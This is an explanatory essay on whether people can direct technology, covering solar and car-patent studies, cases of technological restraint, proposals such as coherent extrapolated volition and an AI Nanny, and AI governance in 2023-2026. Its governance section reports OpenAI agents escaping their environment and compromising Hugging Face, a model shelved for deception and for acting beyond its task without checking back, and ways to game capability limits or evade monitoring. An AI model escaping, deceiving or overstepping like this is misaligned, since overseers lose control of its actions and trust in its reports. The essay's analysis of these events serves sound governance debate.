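Governments can also steer people towards a technology by subsidising it. Japan subsidised rooftop solar panels in the 1990s. From 2000, Germany guaranteed people who installed panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years. Solar power cost far more than power from other sources at the time, so few people would have bought panels without this support.

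Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, studied why the price of solar panels fell. Earlier research had mostly observed that costs dropped as total production rose, which cannot show whether one caused the other. Kavlak and colleagues wrote an equation for the cost of a panel and put in figures for each of three years.

| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
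|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per watt, in 2015 dollars | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |
| Share of sunlight turned into electricity | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Thickness of the silicon, in thousandths of a millimetre | 500 | 300 | 180 |
| Typical factory's yearly output, in megawatts | 1 | 13 | 1,000 |

The causes overlap, so their separate effects do not add up to the total fall in cost. If engineers double a solar panel's efficiency, the cost per watt halves. If they also halve the cost of making the panel, the cost per watt halves again, and the total fall is 75 percent, not 100. Kavlak and colleagues developed a way to divide the total among overlapping causes. By their method, better efficiency accounted for almost a quarter of the fall from 1980 to 2012, and bigger factories accounted for almost 40 percent of the fall after 2001. In their equation, a factory that makes ten times as many panels spends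 about 46 percent less per panel on costs such as labour, electricity and equipment.

They then asked how much of the fall depended on policies that created customers, such as Germany's guaranteed prices. Companies build bigger factories and pay for research when they expect sales. If private companies produced half of the gains from research, these policies account for about 60 percent of the fall, or about $17 of the $28. If private research achieved nothing, which is unlikely, the policies still account for about a third.

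These estimates may be somewhat high because they credit the policies with all the market's growth, though some customers, such as owners of remote buildings, would have bought panels anyway. But the general conclusion is convincing. MIT News reports that the cost of panels fell 99 percent over four decades and that the government policies that helped markets grow were critical.

Public opposition and new rules, by contrast, slowed the construction of nuclear plants from about 1970. Until then, nuclear power had been getting cheaper as companies built more plants. AI Impacts estimates that safety regulation raised the cost of building a plant in the United States tenfold. Engineers also learned less because they built fewer plants and ran fewer small experiments with new designs. In both cases, governments changed how fast a technology improved by changing how much of it people built.

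### Fuel prices and car patents

Taxes can redirect inventors as well as buyers. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) asked whether carmakers invent different things when fuel gets more expensive. They compared "clean" patents, on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, with "dirty" patents, on petrol and diesel engines. They counted only inventions patented in all of Europe, Japan and the United States, since a company is unlikely to pay for all three patents unless it thinks the idea is valuable.

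Fuel prices often rise everywhere at once, along with many other things that affect inventors. To separate the effect of fuel prices, Aghion and colleagues used the fact that carmakers do different shares of their business in each country. Suppose one company does 70 percent of its business in Japan and another does 30 percent. If a new Japanese tax raises fuel prices there by 20 percent, the average fuel price facing the first company rises by about 14 percent, and the one facing the second by about 6 percent. If the first company then shifts further towards clean patents than the second, and the pattern repeats across 80 countries and several decades, fuel prices are probably the cause. The result also held when the researchers used only fuel taxes instead of full prices.

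A 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and about 6 percent fewer dirty ones. Companies also tended to keep inventing the same kind of technology as before, and to follow other companies in the countries where their inventors lived.

This history limits what a tax can do at first. Suppose a company files 100 dirty patents and 20 clean ones a year. If fuel becomes 50 percent more expensive, it would file about 80 dirty patents and 30 clean ones by those estimates, so it would still work mostly on petrol engines. But extra clean patents in one year make more of them likely the next, so a lasting tax can have a much larger effect than its first year suggests.

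The study counts patents rather than cars on the road, and governments that tax fuel heavily may also support clean cars in other ways, which could explain some of the result. It also covers two technologies that do roughly the same job. It is good evidence that people can choose the form of a technology, as Drago hopes to do with AI tools that help workers, but it provides little evidence about whether they can do without a technology that has no substitute.

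### Does the rule fit these cases?

| Technology | Gain to whoever adopts it | Substitute | Could outsiders see a breach? | Main enforcer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small, slow | IVF, donors | Sometimes | National laws | Held for 30 years so far |
| Heritable gene editing | Small so far | Embryo screening | Only afterwards | National laws | One known breach, in 2018 |
| CFCs | Moderate | Other chemicals | Yes | Treaty members, through trade | Held, with one large breach |
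| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear weapons | Rarely | Almost nobody | Broken in secret for almost 20 years |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | An ally's protection | Usually | Inspectors and great powers | Nine countries have them |
| Strong encryption | Large, immediate | None as good | No | The US government | Collapsed within a decade |

At first sight, the table supports Barnett and colleagues. Restraint worked best when the technology offered little benefit or had a good substitute, and it broke down when the benefit was large and immediate.

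But strong encryption fits the rule less well than it seems to. The United States used it and tried to keep it from other people. Two of the older examples given for the rule have the same problem. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers but could not stop the spread of Protestantism. These governments had already accepted the technology and wanted to control who used it. Their failures show how hard that is, but not what happens when most of the countries able to build something agree not to build it.

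Nuclear weapons are the most important case because they were as close to overwhelming as any technology in history. Their history supports the rule if it means that somebody will build such a technology. But Barnett and colleagues also argue that a nation which refuses AI "will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world", and the nuclear case doesn't support that as a general rule. Germany and Japan became two of the richest countries without nuclear weapons of their own. They could do so partly because the United States protected them, so other countries may be able to refuse a powerful technology only if somebody shares its benefits.

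AI Impacts has looked for cases in which the temptation to pursue a technology was greater. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that its researchers have investigated: nuclear power, challenge trials and geoengineering. Some countries restrict nuclear power, at an estimated loss of $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.

In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts thinks such trials could have brought forward the COVID-19 vaccines by more than a month. In its list, it estimates that 100,000 to a million lives were lost because the trials weren't run, although in its summary of the research it claims only "many thousands". Companies held off on the trials because of medical ethics and the boards that approve experiments. Those boards get the blame if a volunteer dies but little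 credit if a vaccine arrives sooner.

Geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that by mid-century it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented even small experiments.

Barnett and colleagues could answer that whoever adopted these technologies would not have received most of the benefit, and AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little more by selling vaccines a month earlier. The answer works less well for geoengineering. Using the lowest estimate of its value and the highest estimate of its cost, a country that received just 3 percent of the benefit would gain $30 billion a year for $10 billion. That country would also be blamed for every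 drought and flood that followed, and the effects of warming are not yet bad enough to make most governments take that risk. If no country has used geoengineering by 2050, when the estimated gain would be much larger and would arrive within months or years, that will be hard to reconcile with the rule.

### Can anyone state the rule in advance?

To answer Drago's objection that the rule is unfalsifiable, someone has to define "quick" and "overwhelming" before looking at the outcome. For example, the rule might cover any technology that would let a country defeat or out-produce its rivals within ten years, that at least ten countries could build, and whose substitutes all cost at least twice as much.

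Historians know what happened, so they cannot apply such a test fairly to the past, but they can use what people believed at the time. Kennedy, who was well informed, forecast that the attraction of nuclear weapons would overcome the reluctance of many governments. Anyone who used the rule in 1963 to predict how far the weapons would spread would probably have agreed with him, and been badly wrong by 1975.

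The rule still holds if it means only that at least one country will build the technology, but that version is much easier to satisfy and much less useful. A world in which two closely watched projects have superintelligence would be very different from one in which two hundred do, yet both would satisfy the rule. The weaker version is still alarming to anyone who thinks a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

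The rule also covers only technologies that benefit their adopters. Self-improving AI would give its builders an overwhelming advantage if they could control it, and none if it killed them. So nobody can use the rule to predict whether governments would refuse superintelligence without first establishing how dangerous it is. Governments would then have to believe the answer, and they ignored good evidence about leaded petrol for decades.

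### The cases nobody recorded

Abandoned technologies leave few traces, which makes it hard to collect a fair sample of cases. Histories of a war describe the weapons armies used, but a weapon that a committee rejected may be recorded only in a file. Suppose people considered 1,000 tempting technologies, built 800 and refused 200. If historians know about 95 percent of the ones built but only 20 percent of the ones refused, their records will include 760 built technologies and 40 refused ones. The refusal rate will appear to be 5 percent when it is actually 20 percent.

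People who search for cases of restraint can make the opposite mistake. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* finds possible cases by brainstorming, asking other people and reading. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it cannot show how often restraint works, because nobody has compiled a matching list of failures. The AI-governance researcher Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and says many need much more investigation.

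Some apparent examples of people restraining a technology may be cases where they simply chose a better one. Electric cars were popular in the United States around 1900 and then nearly disappeared. One explanation is that buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine. A simpler one is that batteries stored too little energy for long journeys.

A short delay can also look like a decision to abandon a technology. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) recounts that the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, offered safety guidelines and recommended that the research continue. By 1978 researchers had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria.

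Barnett and colleagues make a similar point about human cloning, which people have refused for only about one generation. A ban with a 2 percent chance of failing each year has a 55 percent chance of lasting thirty years, but only a 2 percent chance of lasting two hundred. After thirty years, most such bans would look like successes, although nearly all would eventually fail.

One way to tell lasting restraint from delay is to check whether breaches become less common over time. Five countries tested nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1964, about one every four years. In the 62 years since, another five have built them, about one every twelve years, even though the knowledge has spread and many more countries could now afford to. This slowdown suggests that restraint did more than delay the spread of nuclear weapons by a few years, though part of it may be because the countries that most wanted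 the bomb built it first.

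## Could a smarter machine make the choices for people?

Governments used ordinary human judgment to limit CFCs and nuclear weapons, but the same judgment had led them to allow leaded petrol for decades. Many singularitarians thought judgment this unreliable should not decide the future of the species, and they wanted people to build better judgment first.

Yudkowsky made this one of his principles in 2000 and called it Intelligence. He asked whether a hunter-gatherer could have predicted Socrates, or Socrates the nineteenth century. Because people keep discovering arguments that earlier generations never heard, he concluded that almost everyone in the past, including his younger self, "would have gotten it wrong" on the deepest questions. He expected he was still missing at least as many fundamental arguments as he had found, and called this his ultimate reason for being a singularitarian.

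Many past societies accepted slavery, which gives us good reason to suspect that our own accepts something just as bad. But greater intelligence would not necessarily correct such moral errors. Bostrom's bench-making superintelligence, for example, would only get better at making benches. Once Yudkowsky stopped expecting good values to come with intelligence, he needed a way to tie the machine's intelligence to what people want.

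### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagined a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is there. It is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for the choice Fred would make if he knew better.

He proposed that a superintelligence act on the volition of humanity as a whole. It would model the minds of everyone alive and then work out what they would want after several changes:

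1. They know more, so Fred no longer has a false belief about the box.
2. They think faster and consider more arguments.
3. They are more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also wishes he hated nobody, the AI leaves out the wish to kill.
4. They have developed together, influencing one another as real people do.

The AI would act only where the resulting wishes largely agreed. It would also check whether these improved people would want a different procedure and, if so, adopt it. If a machine could do all this, Hayek's objection that planners cannot collect what people know would not apply to it, but that is a large assumption.

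Yudkowsky thought that a strong, settled wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a mild, confused preference held by 60 percent. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. The AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it might stop people from destroying the cheesecake they have. If people's wishes were too unpredictable to work out, the AI should stop safely instead of guessing.

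### A nanny for two hundred years

Ben Goertzel, who had questioned spontaneous order on the Extropians' email list, thought nobody had any idea how to build such a machine. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he proposed a more limited guardian that would hold back the singularity while people worked out how to make it go well. He gave five premises:

1. People cannot practically halt the advance of technology.
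2. Technology lets smaller and smaller groups do more and more damage.
3. People are becoming less able to monitor it and prevent disasters.
4. A guardian would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good singularity.
5. A permanent or very long halt to new technology would be undesirable.

The AI Nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its goals would include ending disease and scarcity, blocking technologies that threatened its work, and avoiding actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about them in advance. Its design would strongly discourage it from changing its goals or quickly becoming more intelligent, and it would have to hand control to a smarter AI within 200 years. The 2012 journal article *Should Humanity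 Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also discusses a nanny that would prevent a singularity permanently.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Goertzel avoided the hard problem of keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself into something far more intelligent. But his AI nanny would still have to interpret vague goals correctly while controlling much of the planet. He proposed telling it to stay open to having misunderstood them, but admitted that it might misunderstand that instruction too. One reader objected that somebody else might build a powerful AI before the nanny was ready.

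Goertzel, who disliked bosses and bureaucracies, agreed that the idea was "odious". He thought the same of government, which he considered necessary anyway.

### One authority at the top

If nobody could resist the nanny, it would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005). A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively controls the main features of its territory, such as taxation.

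A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code, if enough people followed it and treated fellow followers better than others. A singleton might leave people to run most of their own affairs, as a liberal state does.

Any singleton could solve global coordination problems. In the game with two AI developers, for example, it could impose a penalty large enough to make both pause. Bostrom thought intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually.

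Bostrom also warned that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket". If each of a hundred countries of equal size has a 10 percent chance of becoming a tyranny, on average ten do, and some of their people can flee to the other ninety. If a single authority with the same 10 percent chance governs everyone, the expected share of people living under tyranny is still 10 percent, but if it does become a tyranny, nobody can flee and no better-run country can overtake it. Bostrom thought surveillance and mind control might make such a regime permanent.

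### AI that helps people decide

Existing AI can help people make decisions together without deciding for them. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine to find common ground in small groups. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each person writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule then uses the predicted rankings to pick a statement. People criticise that statement, and the system drafts new ones.

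In experiments published in 2024, participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups became less divided. The system first gave minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, but after participants criticized its statements, it tended to give those views more weight than that. It uses rankings partly because people might exaggerate how strongly they feel. Extrapolated volition does count strength of feeling, which makes sense only if the AI can read minds well enough to spot exaggeration.

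In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that only asked questions. They had 1,173 Americans discuss policies, such as police use of live facial recognition, in 391 groups of three. Before the discussion, people in some groups spent seven minutes with the chatbot, which asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

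The chatbot groups had better discussions, according to an index based on whether members gave reasons, respected counterarguments and looked for consensus. On average, they scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot group would score higher than a randomly chosen video group about 59 percent of the time. Most of the benefit came in groups with members on both sides of the issue.

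This is a modest improvement in how people argue, and the index does not measure whether they reach better decisions. The same AI model both guided the reflection and scored the discussions, though checks by a second model and by people supported its scores.

AI may help forecasters too, but their own skill still seems to matter. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) describes 26 three-person teams, 14 of which could use an AI model. The members' abilities predicted the assisted teams' accuracy, but the models' benchmark scores did not. The study included so few assisted teams, and only four models, that it is weak evidence that better models make no difference.

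AI could also help rivals bargain. Suppose one country would pause AI development for at most twelve months, and another insists on a pause of at least six. If both hide their limits to get better terms, the talks may fail. They could instead give their limits privately to an AI mediator they both trusted, which would reveal only that a deal was possible.

### Who chooses the judge?

If people cannot judge well enough to steer history, there seems to be little reason to trust them to design the machine that will do it. A mistake in the design could affect every decision the machine made.

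The usual reply is that people need to know less to choose a procedure than to choose an outcome. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference article that sets out Yudkowsky's later views, gives the example of two scientists whose figures for the mass of an electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure or a compromise built in, but both might accept one that worked out the answer from evidence. Similarly, ancient Greeks who valued glorious death in battle might have built that value into a superintelligence, but they could instead have chosen a procedure that allowed for the possibility that they were wrong.

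The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody has a list of correct moral answers to test an extrapolation against. Scientists can check a method by seeing whether its predictions come true, and people choose doctors and chess programs by looking at their results.

Voting shows how much can depend on the procedure. Suppose a hundred people rank three options.

| Ranking, best to worst | Number of people |
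|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 |
| C, B, A | 35 |
| B, C, A | 25 |

Option A has the most first choices, so it wins if only first choices count. In a run-off between the two leading options, C beats A by 60 votes to 40. If people compare the options in pairs, B wins, beating A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. Three sensible rules give three different winners, so anyone who could foresee the rankings would have a reason to fight over which rule to use.

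Still, if extinction were added as a fourth option and everyone ranked it last, none of these rules would choose it. People may therefore know enough to choose a procedure that avoids an obvious disaster, even if they don't know which one would find the best future.

Extrapolating people's wishes would require the designers to make many more choices than an election does, including whose wishes count. Yudkowsky favoured giving equal weight to everyone alive, partly because it was a simple rule that people might agree on. A commenter on the Arbital article replied that others could argue for including future generations or everyone who has ever lived, or for weighting people by their present influence. Powerful people might fight a plan that gave them no more say than anyone else.

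The designers would also have to decide what counts as improving a person. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a mathematical puzzle. If enough knowledge would turn the hunter-gatherer into someone like the scientist, it is unclear whether the resulting wishes would still be the hunter-gatherer's.

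Yudkowsky answered that the first procedure only had to be good enough for the improved people to write a better one. That could correct many mistakes, but if the designers left out a group, it would not reliably correct the omission, because the group's members would have no say in the revision and would depend on the others to include them. He wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and acknowledged that different starting points might lead to different results.

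### When improved people still disagree

Disagreement would matter little if people disagreed only about things the AI could leave alone. If everyone wanted to survive but disagreed about pizza toppings, the AI could protect their lives and let them choose their own pizza. Yudkowsky also hoped that many serious conflicts would shrink as people learned more. When two peoples hate each other, they want opposite things, but the members of both who wish everybody well want much the same thing, so their wishes reinforce each other.

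He could not be sure of this. He imagined that 80 percent of people might remain selfish even after the improvements, and vote to exclude the other 20 percent or to let anyone create and torture artificial minds. He called this "a real possibility", but thought that programmers who rigged the procedure to prevent it would be taking over the world.

The Arbital article later proposed guarding against a cruel majority by giving the project's contributors a veto that nobody else had. Their improved wishes would determine a single yes-or-no vote on the result. If the vote was no, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that they would pursue without regard for anyone else if they had the power. If the contributors rejected that result too, the AI would shut down.

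Bostrom suggested handling moral disagreement through an imagined parliament, whose members bargain knowing that if they fail to agree, one of them, picked at random, will decide everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this seemingly fair procedure could have terrible results if a few members wanted to hurt the rest.

Suppose 1 percent want to create a hell for everyone else. If a good future is worth 1, no future 0 and this hell −100, a random choice gives the other 99 percent an average of −0.01, which is worse than no future. They would therefore give up almost anything to avoid the random choice, and the 1 percent could demand nearly the whole future.

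Yudkowsky agreed in a note added in 2023. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to put extrapolated volition into practice. This strongly supports the objection about choosing the judge.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* warns that people might successfully build an AI to pursue a goal with a hidden flaw. Goertzel answered only "Oops" when he considered what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw in the nanny soon after it started, too late to undo the mistake.

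Yudkowsky suggested that a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person, might look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no. But a good future could horrify someone from the present. He thought that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

A fallible judge could still help a great deal. Suppose 10 out of 100 proposed futures are disastrous, and the judge rejects nine of those but also rejects 27 of the 90 good ones. That leaves 63 good futures and one disaster, so the risk of disaster falls from 10 percent to about 1.6 percent. The calculation assumes that the AI describes the futures accurately to the judge. The judge would also have to avoid rejecting futures just because they contained too little of what he liked.

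Yudkowsky came to think that extrapolated volition should not be the first thing anyone tries. The Arbital article recommends that the first advanced AI carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and leaves extrapolated volition for a second AI. In his note from 2023, the year he called for a worldwide halt, Yudkowsky doubted that people without enhanced intelligence ("baseline humans") should attempt it at all, however long they deliberated.

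People would have to make some decisions before they had a machine they could trust, including who should build it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that rapid progress is likely to bring a quick series of choices that are hard to reverse, and that people cannot always leave those choices to future AI.

### Would people still be in charge?

Yudkowsky described his plan as "humanity solving its own problems", at least in a very abstract way, because people would have designed and paid for the machine. He also expected people to take over from the machine by voting directly once they were wise enough. But his plan falls short of collective direction, because a few programmers would make the choice and everyone else would contribute a model of their mind without discussing or voting. The public could collectively choose to build the machine, but that might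 be its last important choice for a long time.

With the Habermas Machine, people write their own opinions, criticise the result and can reject it. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives deliberate for people, because people have limited time for discussion. This could let far more people take part. But someone who never checked what her representative said would have handed over much of the choice, even if the representative predicted her views well.

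An AI that knew where the diamond was could tell Fred. If he then asked for box B, nobody would need to act on his extrapolated wishes. Unless there was no time to explain, extrapolation would change the result only if Fred still refused or could not understand the explanation. In those cases, the result looks least like his own choice. Yudkowsky thought that a human friend should respect Fred's refusal, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too eager to interfere. He thought different rules applied to a superintelligence. It might predict Fred's wishes much better than a friend could, but Fred would have no way to check the prediction.

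## Is anyone directing self-improving AI today?

Nobody has yet built a machine fit to judge what humanity would want, so people have to make decisions about AI through existing institutions. Since 2023, petitioners, companies, governments and campaigners have tried to slow AI down, hold parts of it back or attach conditions to it.

### Two petitions

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading company announced a pause and no government imposed one. Sam Altman said that April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he was describing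 OpenAI's own schedule and did not agree to the letter's terms.

Progress then sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index combining many tests grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had over the previous two years. The letter may still have helped build support for regulation. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report safety tests of their largest models, but President Trump cancelled that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

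The institute published a shorter statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. No major government had adopted such a ban by early December 2026, though some of the companies building the technology were asking for limits themselves.

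### Companies that held back

In August 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were supposed to work in and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its work on its most advanced models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

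On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on a test of whether it stayed within its authorised task and on another of whether it reported its actions.

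OpenAI made this costly decision based on evidence, without a court or regulator forcing it to. But the decision stopped only one model, and OpenAI kept releasing others. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A company that improves its models twice as fast as before can lose a month and still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 22 months.

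Cancelling a release also does little to slow self-improvement, since the company can still use the model for its own research. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs writes that the company required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment test before staff could use it widely. Such a test could interrupt the feedback loop, provided the company was willing to fail a model its own researchers wanted.

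Anthropic has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that directly addresses AI self-improvement. On 10 November, the company announced in an amended filing for investors that it had met this threshold. The threshold applies if the company observes a large enough speed-up or expects one, and Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models.

Research can continue after the threshold is met. Under its policy, Anthropic responds to growing capabilities mainly by strengthening safeguards and publishing reports on the risks. In February 2026 the company dropped its original promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The threshold therefore serves as a warning, and Anthropic itself decides how to respond.

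### A speed limit for AI

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and each lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing the next one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

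They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, following Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Companies build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and training rewards it for success. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage:

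perplexity = e^loss, where loss is the average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. If p is always one tenth, the perplexity is 10, as though the model were guessing among ten equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit would forbid companies from going below a certain perplexity until they could monitor their models well enough.

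Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer published three objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and released Anthropic's own figures, but he thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One problem with a limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's response to a proposed AI speed limit. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so the limit could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

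Kaplan also thinks companies could make a model's perplexity look worse with almost no loss of capability. Suppose a company trains a model to give one word in every hundred a millionth of its proper probability. The average loss rises by about 0.14, and perplexity by about 15 percent, although the model may be nearly as capable as before. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity. They expect that companies could find subtler tricks than this one, which an auditor would notice.

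He also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much a limit would slow progress if companies kept to it. Among models with downloadable weights and the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best open models overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). At that rate, a year's worth of progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown a limit could achieve, because companies would put more effort into whatever it left unrestricted, and he is unsure whether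 the result applies to the leading labs' closed models.

Larsen and colleagues add that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If those methods improved threefold a year, a company that broke the limit after two years could use a ninefold improvement at once. They also suspect that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the proposal because they think a delay is useful even if companies later make up some of the lost progress, and because companies could improve a weak standard once they had one.

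Besides perplexity, Kaplan wants labs to track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. The last is the most directly related to an intelligence explosion, and it is hard for outsiders to check, as METR found when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence.

The two companies disagree about the measuring instrument but agree that labs may need to slow down together, which is a large change from 2023. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and argued that without shared rules, cautious labs would fall behind. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or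 what would happen to a lab that broke it.

### A voluntary system with compulsory powers

The American government has more power over these companies than they have over one another. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to let officials examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. A classified testing process determines which models qualify, according to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The order forbids officials from turning the system into compulsory licensing.

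On 12 June the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Officials ordered a halt to foreign use, and Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. Brennan Center (2026) called the ban on foreign users of Fable 5 "chaotic". *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) used the episode to assess how the government was regulating AI.

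OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. A company might refuse a request with no legal force, but it would know that officials had just taken a rival's best products off the market for 19 days.

This is good evidence that a government can stop a powerful AI model quickly, since Land's theory predicts that officials would act too late. It is weaker evidence that governments can direct self-improving AI, because the 30-day review concerns what a company shares with others. During that month, the company could still use the model to help design its successor.

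The public also knows little about how the system works. Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early November, The Information reported that they were still refusing to release it. A critic in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called the secrecy "egregious", partly because most lab employees have no security clearance and could not learn the rules they worked under. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test for dangerous cyber abilities could help an attacker, but that risk would not justify hiding which kinds of model the framework covers or how a company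 can appeal.

The framework also leaves out powerful models with openly available weights, including the best Chinese ones, as Axios explains in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow way to regulate such models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks export controls can still help, but only at certain points in the supply chain, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

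### Chips, exports and rivalry with China

Advanced chips are the easiest part of that chain to control. Since 19 November, an American rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese labs had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these rented chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times.

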